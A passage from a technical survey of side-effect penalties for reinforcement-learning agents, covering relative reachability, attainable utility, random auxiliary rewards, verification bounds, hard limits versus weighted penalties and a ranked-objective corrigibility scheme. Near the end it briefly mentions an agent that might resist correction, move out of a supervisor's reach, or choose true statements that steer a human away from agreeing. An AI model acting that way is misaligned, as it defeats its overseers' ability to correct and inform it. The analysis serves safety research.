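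Binary goals can also miss damage that disrupts tasks that take time. Suppose the robot damages a lamp so that it goes out after every step and takes another step to relight. The goal "the lamp is lit" is still reachable, so without discounting there is no loss. But reading requires the lamp to stay lit. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for each lit step is worth 10 with a working lamp and about 5.3 with the damaged one, so attainable utility can detect the damage with a single auxiliary reward. Reachability can detect it only if the list includes a goal that specifies the lamp's condition.

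Krakovna and colleagues claim only that tasks can often be decomposed, which is reasonable for tasks involving separate, durable objects. A designer who shortens the list of tasks should add combined goals for tasks that use the same supplies, and use per-step rewards for conditions that have to last.

### Random reward functions

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues create each auxiliary reward function by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the functions have no intended meaning. They argue that the ability to achieve one goal is often linked to the ability to achieve others. Broken factory equipment, for example, hinders many objectives, including the correct one that the designer failed to specify. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary objectives may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

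If the attainable values of different rewards were unrelated, Turner and colleagues would have expected to need an enormous number of rewards before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". Five were enough, which they take as evidence that the values are correlated.

A rough calculation makes the small number of reward functions plausible. If the agent can stay in any state and discounts future reward very little, the value of a random reward function depends mainly on the best state the agent can reach. An action that makes half of all states unreachable removes this best state with probability ½. The chance that none of five independent reward functions loses its best state is 1 in 32.

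But even when random rewards detect a loss, they can give it a very low score. The highest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1 averages *n*/(*n* + 1). In the ten-vase model, the best reachable state therefore has an average reward of 0.999 at first and 0.998 after one vase breaks, because one of the remaining 512 states is almost always nearly as good. The table compares the scores for three auxiliary sets, measured against a baseline agent that does nothing. The random-reward column gives the average drop in the best reachable reward.

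| Vases broken | All states equally | One goal per vase | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.5 | 0.029 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.499 |

When all states have equal weight, the first vase the robot breaks adds the most to the score, but when rewards are random, the last one does. A limit of 0.05 on the random-reward score would let the robot break five of the ten vases.

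### Random rewards in SafeLife

Assigning an independent random reward to every state is impractical in SafeLife because the agent would need too much experience to learn the values. Turner and colleagues instead tested two ways of generating a single auxiliary reward.

In the main version, the reward came from the encoder mentioned earlier, which learned to compress images of the game by training on 100,000 examples the agent collected while moving at random. The agent then spent a million steps learning the values of this reward and 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty, whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The alternative version used a random projection to calculate the reward as a randomly weighted sum of the brightness values in a reduced image.

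The random projection was usually less effective than the encoder. It made no difference on the cell-removal task. It came closest to the encoder on the task with randomly appearing cells, where side effects were 52 per cent of the unpenalised agent's, compared with 39 per cent with the encoder. Turner and colleagues suggest that the encoder may provide more structure than a random projection. If so, the good results depended partly on what the encoder had learned about the game and are therefore weaker evidence for using arbitrary rewards.

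The results also varied between sets of levels. Each agent trained on a group of eight randomly generated levels and was tested on the same levels. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task with the same settings, the encoder version caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised agent, instead of 28 per cent as many.

Turner and colleagues were surprised that using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave poor results, since larger sets had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. But the encoder in these runs produced only one number, so according to the paper's description, every auxiliary reward was that number or a rescaled copy of it. The agent therefore learned the values of essentially the same reward several times, and the comparison can't show whether a more varied set would have helped.

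### A test with a trapped person

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) returned to using random rewards, with 30 independent ones on small grids and a penalty that counts only losses. Their agent can shorten its route by permanently destroying water vats.

With the penalty, the share of vats left intact rose from 4 per cent to more than 99 per cent on the simplest layout, but only from 50 to 67 per cent on a more complicated one.

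Another layout has a person trapped in a vat on the agent's shortest route. Without the penalty, the agent smashed the vat and so happened to free the person in 99 per cent of episodes. With the penalty, it almost always left the vat intact, freeing the person in only 0.3 per cent. The random rewards measured what the agent itself could attain, so the penalty counted breaking this vat as damage, just as it did for any other vat. Tong and colleagues then added a bonus that evaluates the same random rewards from the trapped person's position, and the rescue rate rose to 99.8 per cent.

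### Tasks the agent may actually be given

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues speculate that a small set of rewards related to the agent's work would be enough when the agent can't observe everything. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets. When the agent later receives a more ambitious task, the values it learned for these three jobs become its auxiliary set. It is then penalised for damaging vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, without anyone having to list each possible mistake.

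They did not test this idea. It would make a specification easier to understand, because a limit could require keeping 95 per cent of the ability to clean. But a painting in the hall would be protected only if damaging it affected one of the three jobs.

Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, tested a related method that uses realistic tasks and assumes each environment has its own distribution of them. A robot told to clear a dining table may find it quickest to put a dirty plate on the desk, but a plate in the sink is easier to wash later. The planner therefore minimises the cost of the current task plus the expected cost of the next one. In a simulated world of coloured blocks, with 20 to 25 hand-written tasks per environment, this reduced planning costs by 5 per cent. When the robot could also rearrange the blocks before receiving a task, the reduction was 11 per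 cent.

These figures measure the cost of completing tasks, not the number of side effects. They also depend on a neural network's estimates, because the deployed robot may not know the task distribution or have time to calculate the expected cost.

The method has no inaction baseline, so a robot without a task still gains by rearranging the room. This is an interference incentive under the future-task paper's definition, although a household might welcome the rearranging. A specification could use the same list of tasks but limit only losses compared with doing nothing, which would neither reward nor forbid such preparation.

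### What a verifier can check about the list

Once the designer has fixed the goals and their weights, a verifier can prove a bound on the score for that list, but not that the list is the right one. The proofs in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) don't assume any specific choice of auxiliary rewards, though the paper's examples include one for states from which shutdown is still reachable and one for preserving the power supply. To establish reversibility, the proofs require only that the auxiliary rewards differ enough from the agent's other rewards.

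A verifier can still detect some defects in a list. Suppose a developer adds 90 goals that the robot can't affect, such as "it is daytime", to the ten vase goals and weights all 100 equally. Breaking every vase then scores only 0.1. For each goal, the verifier can compute the largest loss any policy could cause. If this is 0, the goal only dilutes the average. The verifier can also report both the average loss and the largest loss on any single goal, because the complete loss of one vase adds only 0.01 to the average.

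The verifier can also search for irreversible changes that leave the attainable value of every listed goal the same. In the kitchen with the short list of goals, it would find the change from two raw eggs to one raw and one broken. A person could then decide whether the second egg matters and, if it does, add a goal for serving both kinds of egg. In a detailed model, the search might return thousands of harmless changes, such as different patterns of shards. The verifier couldn't sort them by importance, because transition probabilities don't show which changes people mind.

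## Sampled rewards against guarantees for a whole class of rewards

The attainable-utility agents in *Conservative Agency* used 30 random reward functions by default, although five were enough for good behaviour in training. A verifier can compute exactly how much an action reduces the attainable value of each sampled function. But the correct reward function is almost certainly not among the 30, so a specification also has to cover functions outside the sample. The verifier can use the sample to draw statistical conclusions about the whole distribution, or it can prove a bound for every reward function in a class.

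Both approaches need a common scale. If a reward function *r* takes values between 0 and 1 at each step, multiplying its attainable value by 1 − γ gives a scaled value V_r(s) between 0 and 1. The loss for *r* is then max(V_r(s′) − V_r(s), 0), which also lies between 0 and 1, where *s′* is the baseline state.

### What 30 random rewards prove

For one state and one action, each random reward function gives one loss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, limits how far the average of *n* such losses is likely to be from the true average over the distribution:

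P(|sample average − true average| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves this bound for the attainable-utility penalty, which counts all changes. The bound also holds for a penalty that counts only losses, because losses have the same range. It doesn't apply directly to the ratio PENALTY/SCALE.

With 30 rewards, the right-hand side falls to 1 per cent at ε = 0.30. Reducing the margin ε to 0.05 at the same 1 per cent takes 1,060 rewards, because halving the margin requires four times as many samples.

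| Rewards drawn | Margin of error for the average loss (99% confidence) | Share of all rewards that may exceed a limit if every drawn reward passes (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 45% |
| 30 | 0.30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 3% |
| 1,060 | 0.05 | 0.3% |

In the six-state vase model with γ close to 1, the highest random reward the robot can reach averages 6/7 before the direct move and 3/4 after it, so the average loss is 0.107. With 30 samples, the verifier would probably estimate a loss near 0.1, but could guarantee only that the true average is below about 0.4.

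The last column of the table comes from a different test, in which the verifier checks each drawn reward against a limit. If 10 per cent of all rewards exceeded the limit, the chance that 30 draws all pass would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. When all 30 pass, the verifier can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 10 per cent of the distribution exceeds the limit. This test works well on the direct move because about a third of random rewards lose more than 0.1, so 30 draws would almost certainly include one that fails.

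Sampling reward functions does not work on the ten-vase model, where 512 states remain reachable after one vase breaks. A random reward function can lose more than 0.1 only if all 512 states have rewards below 0.9, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, so every sampled function would almost certainly pass. But a reward function that gives 1 for each step that this vase is intact loses all its value when the vase breaks. The verifier's conclusion about the distribution would be correct, but the distribution almost never produces the reward function that the vase's owner cares about.

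### Checking every state and action

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the verifier chose the state and action independently of the sampled rewards. This assumption fails if the designer trained the agent with a penalty based on the same 30 rewards, because the agent will have learned to prefer actions with a low penalty on those rewards, including some whose penalty is low only by chance.

A bound that holds for every state and action at once removes this problem because it holds however the agent chose among them. The verifier gets such a bound by dividing the allowed 1 per cent chance of error among all the state-action pairs. The number of sampled rewards needed grows slowly with the number of pairs. For a margin of 0.05, a single pair requires 1,060 rewards, the 18 pairs in the vase model require 1,638, and a model with a million states and five actions requires 4,145. With 30 rewards,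 the margin in that last model would be 0.59.

The verifier could instead draw new rewards after training and pass a reward only if the loss stays within the limit at every step the finished policy could take. If 30 new rewards pass, the 10 per cent figure applies to the policy as a whole, with no correction for the number of pairs. This uses far fewer samples, but the verifier has to draw new rewards every time the developer retrains the agent in response to a failure.

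Neither method improves the result for the ten vases. Checking more states and actions only makes the statement about the distribution more complete.

### A bound for every reward between 0 and 1

The argument that bounded relative reachability by the unreachability score also works for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. An agent in state *s* can return to the baseline state *s′* and then do whatever is best from there. It can't receive less than 0 on the way, and the delay reduces the value waiting at *s′* by a factor of R(s; s′). Therefore

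V_r(s) ≥ R(s; s′) · V_r(s′)

and, since V_r(s′) is at most 1,

V_r(s′) − V_r(s) ≤ 1 − R(s; s′)

The reachability and the rewards must use the same discount factor. The right-hand side is again the unreachability score, but the bound now also covers rewards for staying in a state or for visiting several states in turn.

Turner and colleagues prove a version of this bound in an appendix to their 2020 paper. If the agent can get from *s* to *s′* with certainty in *k* steps, the scaled loss is at most 1 − γᵏ. They use the result to explain why attainable utility penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. The version with R(s; s′) extends the published result, by the same reasoning, to allow for random delays and a chance of never getting back.

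One reachability query is therefore enough for the whole class, whereas 30 sampled rewards require solving 30 problems. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that probabilistic model checkers can answer such queries.

For the first step of the detour, R(s; s′) is 0.9 and the bound is 0.1. No smaller bound would be correct, because under a reward of 1 for each step at A with the vase intact, a robot that stays at A has a scaled value of 1, and one that has moved to C can get at most 0.9.

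The same construction works whenever the agent can stay in the baseline state *s′* indefinitely. A reward function that gives 1 in *s′* and 0 everywhere else has a scaled value of 1 at *s′* and R(s; s′) at *s*, so the loss is 1 − R(s; s′). In a model where nothing changes unless the agent acts, the worst-case loss over all rewards between 0 and 1 therefore equals the unreachability score and is just as insensitive to the size of the damage.

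This makes the guarantee too strong for tasks such as making an omelette. After any irreversible step the bound is 1, which is correct because the class contains a reward function that rewards only the exact arrangement the agent has just destroyed. Turner and colleagues make the related point about their result that irreversible dynamics often make it impossible to preserve access to the initial state.

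### The exact worst case

The return bound can be much too high if the baseline state would not have lasted. Suppose the vase is already broken and the model includes a counter for the number of steps taken. The counter never decreases, so if the robot walks from A to C, it can never return to the baseline state, and the bound is 1. But on the next step the robot can be in any position it could have reached from A. It can lose only the reward for the present step, so the worst possible loss is 1 − γ = 0.1.

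An exact formula has to compare everything the agent could do from the two states. The derivation here combines standard results and is not taken from a published paper. For a policy that starts in *s*, let *f*(x) be the discounted share of time it spends in state *x*:

f(x) = (1 − γ) · E[number of visits to *x*, with a visit after *t* steps counting as γᵗ]

These visit frequencies add up to 1, and the policy's scaled value under *r* is Σₓ f(x) · r(x). Let F(s) be the set of all visit frequencies that some policy can produce from *s*. The largest possible loss is then

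max over r, max over g in F(s′), min over f in F(s) of Σₓ r(x) · (g(x) − f(x))

Here *g* describes the best policy from the baseline state, and *f* describes the agent's best response from its current state.

The next step is to fix *g* and exchange the remaining maximum and minimum. The minimax theorem allows this because the expression is linear in both *r* and *f* and both sets are convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) proves convexity for visit frequencies over a limited number of steps, and the discounted case works in the same way. After the exchange, the worst reward function is easy to find. It pays 1 wherever *g* is larger than *f* and 0 everywhere else. The sum becomes the total variation distance between *f* and *g*, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. The worst loss is therefore

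max over g in F(s′), min over f in F(s) of TV(f, g)

The agent tries to imitate each policy it could have followed from the baseline, and the worst loss is how far it falls short on the policy that is hardest to imitate. With the step counter, it can imitate every baseline policy exactly from the second step onwards, so the worst loss is 0.1.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* contains a similar but looser bound. It also uses the total variation distance between visit frequencies, but has the agent follow the same policy from both states. One such policy is to stay put, which keeps one robot at A and the other at C forever. The distance between their visit frequencies is then 1 after scaling, so the bound for this harmless walk is 1 instead of 0.1.

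The exact worst case is hard to compute because of the outer maximum. For a given *g*, finding the closest *f* is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. But the resulting distance is a convex function of *g*, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set. The corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in the same state. With three actions, there are 3⁶ = 729 such policies for six states and about 3.5 billion for 20 states. A search that moves from corner to corner can get stuck at one where the distance is larger than at neighbouring corners but not the largest overall.

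Maximising a convex function over a set of this kind is NP-hard in general, though that doesn't prove this particular problem is. The nearest results concern other kinds of uncertainty. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers the problem of minimising an agent's worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy, when the transition probabilities are uncertain instead of the rewards. It proves that this problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, even under strong restrictions on the uncertainty.

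A verifier often doesn't need the exact maximum loss. One reward function with a loss above the limit proves a violation. The verifier can prove compliance by showing that the agent can catch up with any baseline policy within *k* steps, which bounds the loss by 1 − γᵏ. For the walk with the step counter, *k* = 1.

### Choosing a policy before or after the reward is known

The closest published relative of the exact formula comes from research on reward functions that a designer can't fully specify. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines the maximum regret of a policy as its largest loss over all feasible reward functions, and calls the reward function that causes this loss the witness. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) writes the best achievable result as

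min over f, max over g, max over r of Σₓ r(x) · (g(x) − f(x))

The terms are the same as before, but here the agent chooses *f* first and has to keep to it whatever the reward turns out to be. In the formula for lost options, the agent chooses *f* after learning the reward.

The order makes a large difference. If the agent has done nothing, it is in the baseline state and has lost no options, so the formula for lost options gives 0. But an agent that must commit to a policy can still do badly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that if the class contains a reward function and its reverse, every policy loses at least half of what was at stake under one of the two. For example, an agent that doesn't know which of two rooms its owner prefers can do no better than divide its time between them.

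A guarantee over a rich class is therefore realistic only if someone can correct the agent later. The thesis also covers this case. Suppose the agent follows some policy for *t* steps, during which it can always return to its starting state within *k* steps. A supervisor then replaces the policy with the best one for the correct reward. For any reward function at all, the loss is at most

1 − γ^(t + k)

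as a share of the difference between the best and worst values the agent could have attained. The detour in the vase model has *t* = 2 and *k* = 2. The loss is therefore at most 34 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 1.6 per cent at γ = 0.996.

The thesis describes its assumption about the supervisor as optimistic, because an agent might resist correction or move out of the supervisor's reach. It also gives an example in which the agent's first action must lead to one of two states it can never leave. Correction then comes too late, and no policy can avoid the maximum worst-case loss.

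### Rewards built from known features

A specification that has to permit some irreversible actions needs a smaller class. One option is to assume that the correct reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether each vase is intact:

r(x) = w₁ · φ₁(x) + … + w_d · φ_d(x)

Each feature φᵢ takes values between 0 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If people might also value the absence of a feature, the designer can add its opposite as another feature. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* allows any class of rewards defined by linear constraints, including limits on the weights.

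Without those limits, the weights in the ten-vase model can take any values, so one of the possible rewards puts all its weight on the broken vase, and the worst loss is again 1. But if no vase can have more than a fifth of the total weight, the loss is at most 0.2 for breaking one vase and 0.4 for breaking two. Limiting the worst loss to 0.25 then permits one broken vase and forbids two, for every reward function in the class. The designer has to judge how much one vase could matter, but doesn't need to know the exact weight of each.

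A bound for the whole class can also detect losses that are missed when each goal is checked separately, such as the dropped egg in the kitchen with two raw eggs. Suppose the features are "there is a boiled egg" and "there is a fried egg", and delay doesn't matter. A reward that weights them equally is worth 1 before the egg is dropped and ½ afterwards.

The verifier can prove such a bound without trying every combination of weights. It needs an upper bound Uᵢ on how much of each feature the agent could attain from the baseline state, and a single policy that attains an amount mᵢ of each feature from the current state. For any weights, the baseline value is at most Σᵢ wᵢ · Uᵢ and the current value is at least Σᵢ wᵢ · mᵢ, so the loss is at most the largest difference Uᵢ − mᵢ. This derivation, too, uses standard steps and is not taken from a published result.

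In the egg example, the policy could toss a coin to decide how to cook the remaining egg. It then attains ½ of each feature on average, and the bound is ½, which equals the worst loss. With *d* features, the verifier solves *d* problems for the baseline and evaluates one policy, however many states the model has, although each problem gets larger as the model grows.

The SafeLife experiments by Turner and colleagues included a sampled class of this kind. In some runs, the encoder described each image with 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one, and each auxiliary reward was a sum of these numbers with random weights between 0 and 1. In most settings, side effects increased with the number of encoder outputs. Turner and colleagues found that the more complex rewards were harder to learn, which probably made the value estimates less accurate. A verifier with exact values wouldn't have that problem,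 but a bound over all weightings of 64 learned numbers would be hard to relate to anything a person cares about.

### When the correct reward was never drawn

Turner and colleagues' argument for random rewards doesn't require the auxiliary set to contain the correct reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* restates their argument as the claim that actions with large effects on many auxiliary objectives probably have large effects on the true objective too.

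That is a good reason to penalise such actions, but a guarantee needs the converse, that actions with small effects on the auxiliary objectives also have small effects on the true one. Breaking one of the ten vases is a counterexample to the converse.

The sample does give a guarantee if the correct reward is close to one of the drawn rewards. If the two differ by at most ε in every state, each scaled value also differs by at most ε, because it is an average of rewards, and the loss differs by at most 2ε. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves a related bound for a limited number of steps. An agent that optimises the wrong reward loses at most twice the largest difference between the two rewards, summed over the steps.

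But close matches are extremely rare. In the six-state model, a reward for an intact vase is 1 in three states and 0 in the other three. A random reward function is within 0.05 of it in all six states about once in 64 million draws. A grid that comes within 0.05 of every possible reward function would need ten values for each state, or a million reward functions for six states and 10²⁰ for 20 states. With three features, 27,000 combinations of weights achieve the same precision for any number of states.

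Measuring the difference between rewards as an average instead of a maximum makes close matches more common, but a close match then guarantees less. The version of the bound in *Offline Inverse RL* for average differences divides by the smallest probability of a visit under the policy that collected the data. If that policy visits some state only once in a thousand times, the bound becomes a thousand times weaker. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) standardises two reward functions before comparing them, which removes differences that come only from the choice of units. It then bounds the regret from optimising one when the other is correct. This result concerns an agent that pursues the wrong reward, so a verifier could not use it to bound lost options without further work.

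For steps that the agent can quickly reverse, the sample doesn't need to include the correct reward, because the return bound covers every reward function defined on the model's states. The choice of sample or class matters for irreversible steps. To permit the omelette, for example, a specification must exclude reward functions that place too much value on an unbroken egg, and the guarantee fails if the correct reward is one of them.

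## Hard limits instead of weighted penalties

The papers that introduced the three measures add a weighted penalty or bonus to the task reward instead of setting a limit on lost options, so an agent can accept any loss if the task reward is large enough. In the six-state vase model with γ = 0.9 and a relative reachability penalty of weight 1, the robot takes the detour when the reward for arriving at B is 1. When the reward is 4, it breaks the vase, because arriving a step earlier is worth 0.36 and the extra penalty is 0.34.

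Relative reachability never exceeds 1, so the penalty for a single step can't exceed the weight β, whatever the agent destroys. A large enough task reward can therefore outweigh the penalty, and the same is true of attainable utility. Turner and colleagues prove in *Conservative Agency* that multiplying the task reward and the penalty weight λ by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged, so raising the reward tenfold without changing λ has the same effect as dividing λ by ten.

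*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* compares weighted penalties with hard limits more generally. A fixed penalty can keep an agent within the permitted actions if the agent's rewards are bounded and the penalty is large enough. Multiplying each action's value by an acceptability score doesn't work for arbitrary rewards. For example, an action with a score of 0.2 and a value of 6 comes to 1.2, which is higher than a fully acceptable action with a value of 1. A veto that removes unacceptable actions before the agent chooses works however large the rewards are.

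A developer can still train an agent with a penalty and use a verifier to check the finished policy against a hard limit. The penalty's weight then affects whether training produces a policy that passes, but not what the proof guarantees.

### How the papers choose the weight

None of the three main papers bases the weight on how much damage is acceptable. The relative reachability experiments used whichever weight gave the best performance. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. For the agents with exact values, they tried eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 and used the highest at which the agent earned the full task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

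Both rules give only as much protection as the task allows. Suppose position C is missing from the vase model, so the only way from A to B breaks the vase. The model then has four states, and "B, intact" was never reachable. The direct move loses only "A, intact", so its relative reachability score is 1/4 = 0.25. Of the eight weights in the 2020 paper, the highest that lets the robot reach B is 10 in the model with C and 3 without it. At a weight of 3, the robot breaks the vase. The rule would lower the weight in the same way if the object were far more valuable than a vase.

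With C in the model, a limit of 0.1 on each step permits both steps of the detour, which score 0.045 and 0.032, and forbids the direct move, which scores 0.452. Without C, the limit forbids the only route, and a verifier can prove that no permitted policy reaches B. Somebody then has to choose between raising the limit to 0.25 and giving up the task, a choice that tuning the weight would hide.

### The omelette objection

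In their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but consider them too inflexible as a general way to prevent side effects. Their example is a rule that the starting state must always remain reachable, which would forbid the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however high the reward.

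A limit on relative reachability is less rigid than that rule because it can permit some loss, but it can still fail to allow breaking an egg while forbidding breaking a vase. Suppose a model has one egg and one vase, each intact or broken, and no discounting. Breaking either one makes two of the four states unreachable and scores 0.5, so any limit on single steps that permits the omelette also permits breaking the vase. A weighted penalty can avoid this. If the omelette earns 1 and the shortcut through the vase earns 0.09, any weight between 0.36 and 2 makes the robot break the egg and spare the vase.

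The best argument for penalties is that the task reward contains information about which irreversible changes the designer wants, and a hard limit ignores that information. But side-effect measures exist because the task reward may be wrong, and a penalty relies on that reward to decide which losses are worth accepting.

A limit on the total loss since the start can recover some flexibility. Breaking both the egg and the vase scores 0.75, so a total limit of 0.6 permits breaking one but not both. A robot that has to make the omelette must then spare the vase. If the recipe needs two eggs, though, the limit has to be higher, so the designer must know roughly how much irreversible change the task requires.

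### Removing forbidden actions

Krakovna and colleagues cite a precedent for hard limits from earlier work on safe exploration, in which an agent takes no action that would make the starting state too hard to reach. A verifier can apply the same idea to a whole model if the specification uses the stepwise inaction baseline. The score then depends only on the present state and the action, because the baseline is the outcome of doing nothing from that state.

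The verifier computes a certified upper bound on the score of every state-action pair and deletes each pair whose bound exceeds the limit. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions satisfies the specification, even if it is still learning. In the six-state model, the robot can stay or move to either of the other positions, giving 18 state-action pairs. A limit of 0.1 removes two of them, the direct moves from A to B and from B to A while the vase is intact. An ordinary solver can then find the best remaining policy. This policy takes the detour and has a value of 0.81, compared with 0.9 for the direct route.

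Doing nothing always scores 0 under this baseline, so every state keeps at least one permitted action. The verifier should set this score to 0 directly, because bounding the two identical sides of the comparison separately could make inaction appear to break the limit if the values are imprecise. For other actions, an overly loose bound may rule out a harmless action, which can make the task harder but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

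The scores must come from the complete model, including the forbidden actions. Otherwise, deleting each forbidden action would change what is reachable and therefore the scores of the remaining actions.

When outcomes are random, limiting the average score is not enough. Suppose the robot at A has an action that breaks the vase one time in ten and otherwise changes nothing. The action's average score is 0.1 × 0.452 = 0.045, the same as the first step of the detour. A limit of 0.1 on the average permits this action, and the robot could repeat it. To forbid it, the specification has to limit the score of the worst possible outcome, which is 0.452. The comparison must then use the same chance events for the action and for inaction, or inaction could also appear to cause a loss.

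### Tracking the baseline in the model

If the baseline runs from the start of the episode, an action's score depends on both the agent's present state and the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, so the verifier has to know both. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define the value of each future task in their 2020 paper for a pair of states, the agent's own and the baseline's.

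A model that tracks both the current state and the baseline state can need up to |S|² states, or about 505 million for the First Orchard board game. The number is often much smaller in a deterministic model, because doing nothing leads to only one sequence of states. In the vase model, the baseline never leaves "A, intact", so tracking it adds no states. On a conveyor belt that comes to rest after five steps, tracking the baseline multiplies the number of states by at most six.

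Inaction is not always permitted under this baseline, so the verifier has to look further ahead. In the example where the agent opens a door to go to the store, the wind breaks the vase if the agent does nothing after opening the door. If the limit forbids the broken vase, the only permitted action is then to close the door. If the agent could not close the door, it would have no permitted action, so the verifier would have to forbid opening it. The verifier finds such states by working backwards. It deletes the states that exceed the limit, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, then every state with no actions left, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

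*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* tests the difference this makes. In one situation, a thirsty person needs water within two steps, and the only water available is poisoned. The agent could do its own task first without causing immediate harm, so a check of the next step gives that action the best possible score of 1. But the agent would then have too little time to replace the water and serve the person. A check that looks ahead lowers the score to 0.2, and only replacing the water passes. In the experiments, removing the lookahead led to avoidable failures.

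In states where no action meets the threshold, the paper allows only the actions with the highest score. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but the threshold is then no longer a hard limit. To guarantee that the threshold is always met, a verifier would have to prove that the agent never reaches such a state.

A limit also removes most of the incentive to offset that a penalty creates with this baseline. Under a limit of 0.1, the robot that has taken the detour to B gains nothing by walking back to A, because its score of 0.047 is already within the limit and lowering it earns no extra reward.

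### Limits per step and in total

A limit on each step can permit a large loss over many steps. If every step removes 1 per cent of the remaining options, each step stays within a limit of 2 per cent. After 100 steps, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original options are left.

A plain limit on relative reachability can also fail to protect vases when some are already broken, because breaking each vase scores half as much as breaking the one before. In the ten-vase model without discounting, the first scores 0.5 but the fourth only 0.0625. A limit of 0.1 therefore protects a room with ten intact vases, but if three are already broken when the robot arrives, it allows the robot to break the other seven one at a time.

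Dividing each loss by the average reachability of the baseline state fixes this, because every broken vase then costs half of what was left. It also gives a simple guarantee for models in which nothing changes unless the agent acts. If no step loses more than a share *b* of the remaining options, then after *T* steps the agent keeps at least

(1 − b)ᵀ

of its original average reachability. With a limit of 2 per cent and 100 steps, this is 13 per cent. Guaranteeing 95 per cent after 100 steps requires a limit of about 0.05 per cent on each. With γ = 0.9, the first step of the detour already loses 5 per cent, so a limit that tight would stop the robot from walking anywhere. It is usable only if ordinary movement costs nothing, as it does in the vase model without discounting.

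The alternative is to limit the total score. The verifier can add a counter for the remaining budget to the model and forbid any action whose score exceeds what is left. The counter can use units of 0.01, and rounding every score up to a whole unit keeps the check sound. With a budget of 0.1, the counter has 11 possible values, so the six-state model grows to at most 66 states. The detour's total score is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, which is within the budget.

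However, adding up stepwise scores can use up the budget even when nothing is permanently lost. At γ = 0.9, a round trip from A to C and back adds 0.077 to the total. Five trips use 0.38 of a budget of 0.4, although the robot is back where it started and the vase is intact. Comparing the current state with a baseline run from the start avoids this, because the score falls back to 0 when the robot returns.

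### Limits on an expected total

Constrained Markov decision processes are a standard model for maximising reward subject to limits. Turner and colleagues mention them briefly and object that a designer can't be assumed to know all the relevant constraints. A limit on lost options partly answers this objection because it is a single constraint that doesn't require a list of forbidden effects.

The usual constraint limits the expected total score, which makes the problem efficient to solve but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the expected total relative reachability score in the vase model must not exceed 0.2. The direct move scores 0.452 and the detour 0.077. The best policy takes the direct move with a probability of about 0.33 and the detour otherwise, since 0.33 × 0.452 + 0.67 × 0.077 = 0.2. This policy satisfies the constraint but breaks the vase in about a third of runs.

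A weighted penalty is closely related to this constraint. At a weight of 0.24, with penalties added up without discounting, the two routes are equally good, and the random policy is one of the best. If the task reward were 100 times larger, the constrained solution would stay the same, but the matching weight would rise to 24. The constraint therefore fixes the expected damage, which can change under a penalty with a fixed weight. To protect the vase in every run, the specification has to limit the damage in each run instead of the average.

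### Ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps the weighted sum but sets the weights so far apart that task performance can't outweigh safety. The agent has five objectives, in descending order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The low-impact term is a version of attainable utility.

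The method depends on a bounded task. If task utility lies between −B and B, changing the agent's behaviour can improve it by at most 2B. Let *c* be the smallest penalty above 0 that the impact term can produce, and let α₄ and α₅ be the weights of impact and task. The task can never justify an impact if

α₄ · c > 2B · α₅

With *B* = 1 and *c* = 0.01, the impact penalty must have more than 200 times the weight of the task. The paper assumes the penalty takes only finitely many values, so that a smallest one exists.

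In effect, the result limits impact to 0 whenever the agent has an option with no impact. If the term were relative reachability with discounting, the robot in the vase model would never leave A, because every step scores above 0. Without discounting, it would take the detour but never make an omelette. The agent in the paper always asks before acting, so a human could approve the omelette, but the term would still count the broken egg. The proof assumes that some truthful message always leads to no impact. If that assumption fails, the agent could prefer true statements that make the human less likely to agree.

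The impact term also makes the strong assumption that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so its baseline is the present state. If the environment included a moving belt, the term would attribute the belt's effects to the agent. The term uses the agent's beliefs about the state to compare the expected value of each auxiliary utility before and after one step, whereas the original measure calculates how well the agent could pursue each utility later. The impact term would therefore miss the danger to a vase placed on a belt unless one of the auxiliary utilities happened to register it.

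Extending the proof to several steps is harder, because a violation now might improve every later reward. The paper requires each safety margin to exceed

2γ/(1 − γ) · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B · α₅)

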